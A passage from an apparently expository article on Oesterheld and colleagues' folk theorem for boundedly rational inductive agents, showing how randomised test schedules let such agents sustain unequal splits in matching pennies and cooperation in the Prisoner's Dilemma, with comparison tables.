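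In matching pennies, a matcher of this kind therefore earns exactly 1/2 against moves that look random to it. This requires the payoffs to be random relative to the agent's own computing time, not just unpredictable by the hypotheses.

### Cooperation and exploitation without punishment

If neither player's moves look random to the other, many more outcomes are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two of their agents playing against each other. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than its pure maximin value, there are two such agents whose long-run frequencies of play come arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, every such agent earns at least its pure maximin value in the long run, as long as it considers the simplest hypotheses.

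In matching pennies the pure maximin value is 0, so the agents can settle on a split of about 0.9 for the matcher and 0.1 for the mismatcher. The proof's method gives a schedule in which the matcher always estimates 0.5 and the mismatcher always estimates 0.05.

| Share of rounds | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Payoffs | Who tests hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Agreed cycle | Agreed cycle | 0.9, 0.1 on average | Nobody |
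| 1% | Heads | Tails | 0, 1 | Matcher |
| 1% | Tails | Heads | 0, 1 | Matcher |
| 1% | Heads | Heads | 1, 0 | Mismatcher |
| 1% | Tails | Tails | 1, 0 | Mismatcher |

In the agreed cycle, the coins match nine times and differ once. Over all rounds, the matcher earns 0.884 and the mismatcher 0.116, so neither overestimates. With fewer tests, the split would be closer to 0.9 and 0.1.

The mismatcher could do better by turning its coin over in the agreed rounds, and some hypotheses will recommend this and promise 1. But the mismatcher tests them only in the rounds set aside for its tests, where the matcher always matches its move. Every test earns 0, so the loss of each hypothesis that promises more than 0.05 keeps growing, and the mismatcher may reject them all.

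Even a hypothesis that tosses a coin and promises 0.49 fails these tests. A round counts as a test whenever the agent's move coincides with the recommendation. When the schedule has the mismatcher play heads, it tests the coin-tossing hypothesis if the coin also recommends heads. The matcher has already prepared for heads, so the test earns 0. The coin would have earned 1/2 if the mismatcher had followed it in every round, but the coverage condition doesn't require this. This is why the theorem guarantees only the pure maximin value, not the mixed value of 1/2.

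The test schedule must be unpredictable to the hypotheses. If a hypothesis could recognise the test rounds, it could promise 1 in the agreed rounds and 0 in the tests. It would then promise more than the agent's estimate infinitely often without ever failing a test, so the agent would violate the coverage condition. Oesterheld and colleagues use true randomness to choose the test rounds but note that algorithmic randomness would also work. Two deterministic agents can therefore follow such a schedule if they can compute a sequence that looks random to their slower hypotheses. Each agent must know which test the other is carrying out, so the agents don't need to be unpredictable to each other.

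The same method produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both agents cooperate in 96% of rounds. In the other 4%, one agent tests an action while the other defects, and each agent tests each action in 1% of rounds. With Nachbar's payoffs, each earns 3.92 per round on average. When an agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 6, it earns only 1 because its opponent also defects in those rounds. An agent that estimates its own reward at 3 can therefore keep rejecting the hypothesis.

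Unlike the threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated game, this method doesn't require the players to care about later rounds. The agents try to maximise only the current reward, and the opponent's defection comes in the same round as the test, so nobody has to respond to earlier rounds. The possible payoffs also differ. In repeated matching pennies where players can randomise by flipping coins, neither would accept less than 1/2 on average, so no unequal split can last. Oesterheld and colleagues also contrast their result with methods that minimise regret and with *fictitious play*, in which each player replies to the other's average behaviour so far. Both necessarily lead to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

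| | What remains unpredictable | Matching pennies | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who share a reflective oracle and hold others' behaviour fixed | The oracle's answer when two actions are equally good | 1/2 each | Both defect |
| Strict maximisers with optimal predictors | The predictors' random bits, ties and the agents' time limits | Nearly 1/2 each | Both defect nearly always |
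| Boundedly rational inductive agents | To their hypotheses, which rounds are tests | Any split that gives both more than 0 | Mutual cooperation, among many others |

The theorem covers exploitative outcomes as well as mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one agent could always cooperate while the other defected in just under three quarters of the rounds. The exploiter would then receive a payoff of almost 5.5, and the other agent just over 1.

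The proof also constructs the two agents together, with matching schedules, so it doesn't determine what happens when people build agents separately, for example by running two independent auctions. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether the agents' frequencies of play converge to a mixed Nash equilibrium or to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players follow a shared random signal that none of them gains by disobeying. Their folk theorem shows that not all such agents do, since the split of 0.9 and 0.1 in matching pennies is neither kind of equilibrium. Agents that learn in some particular way might still converge to one.
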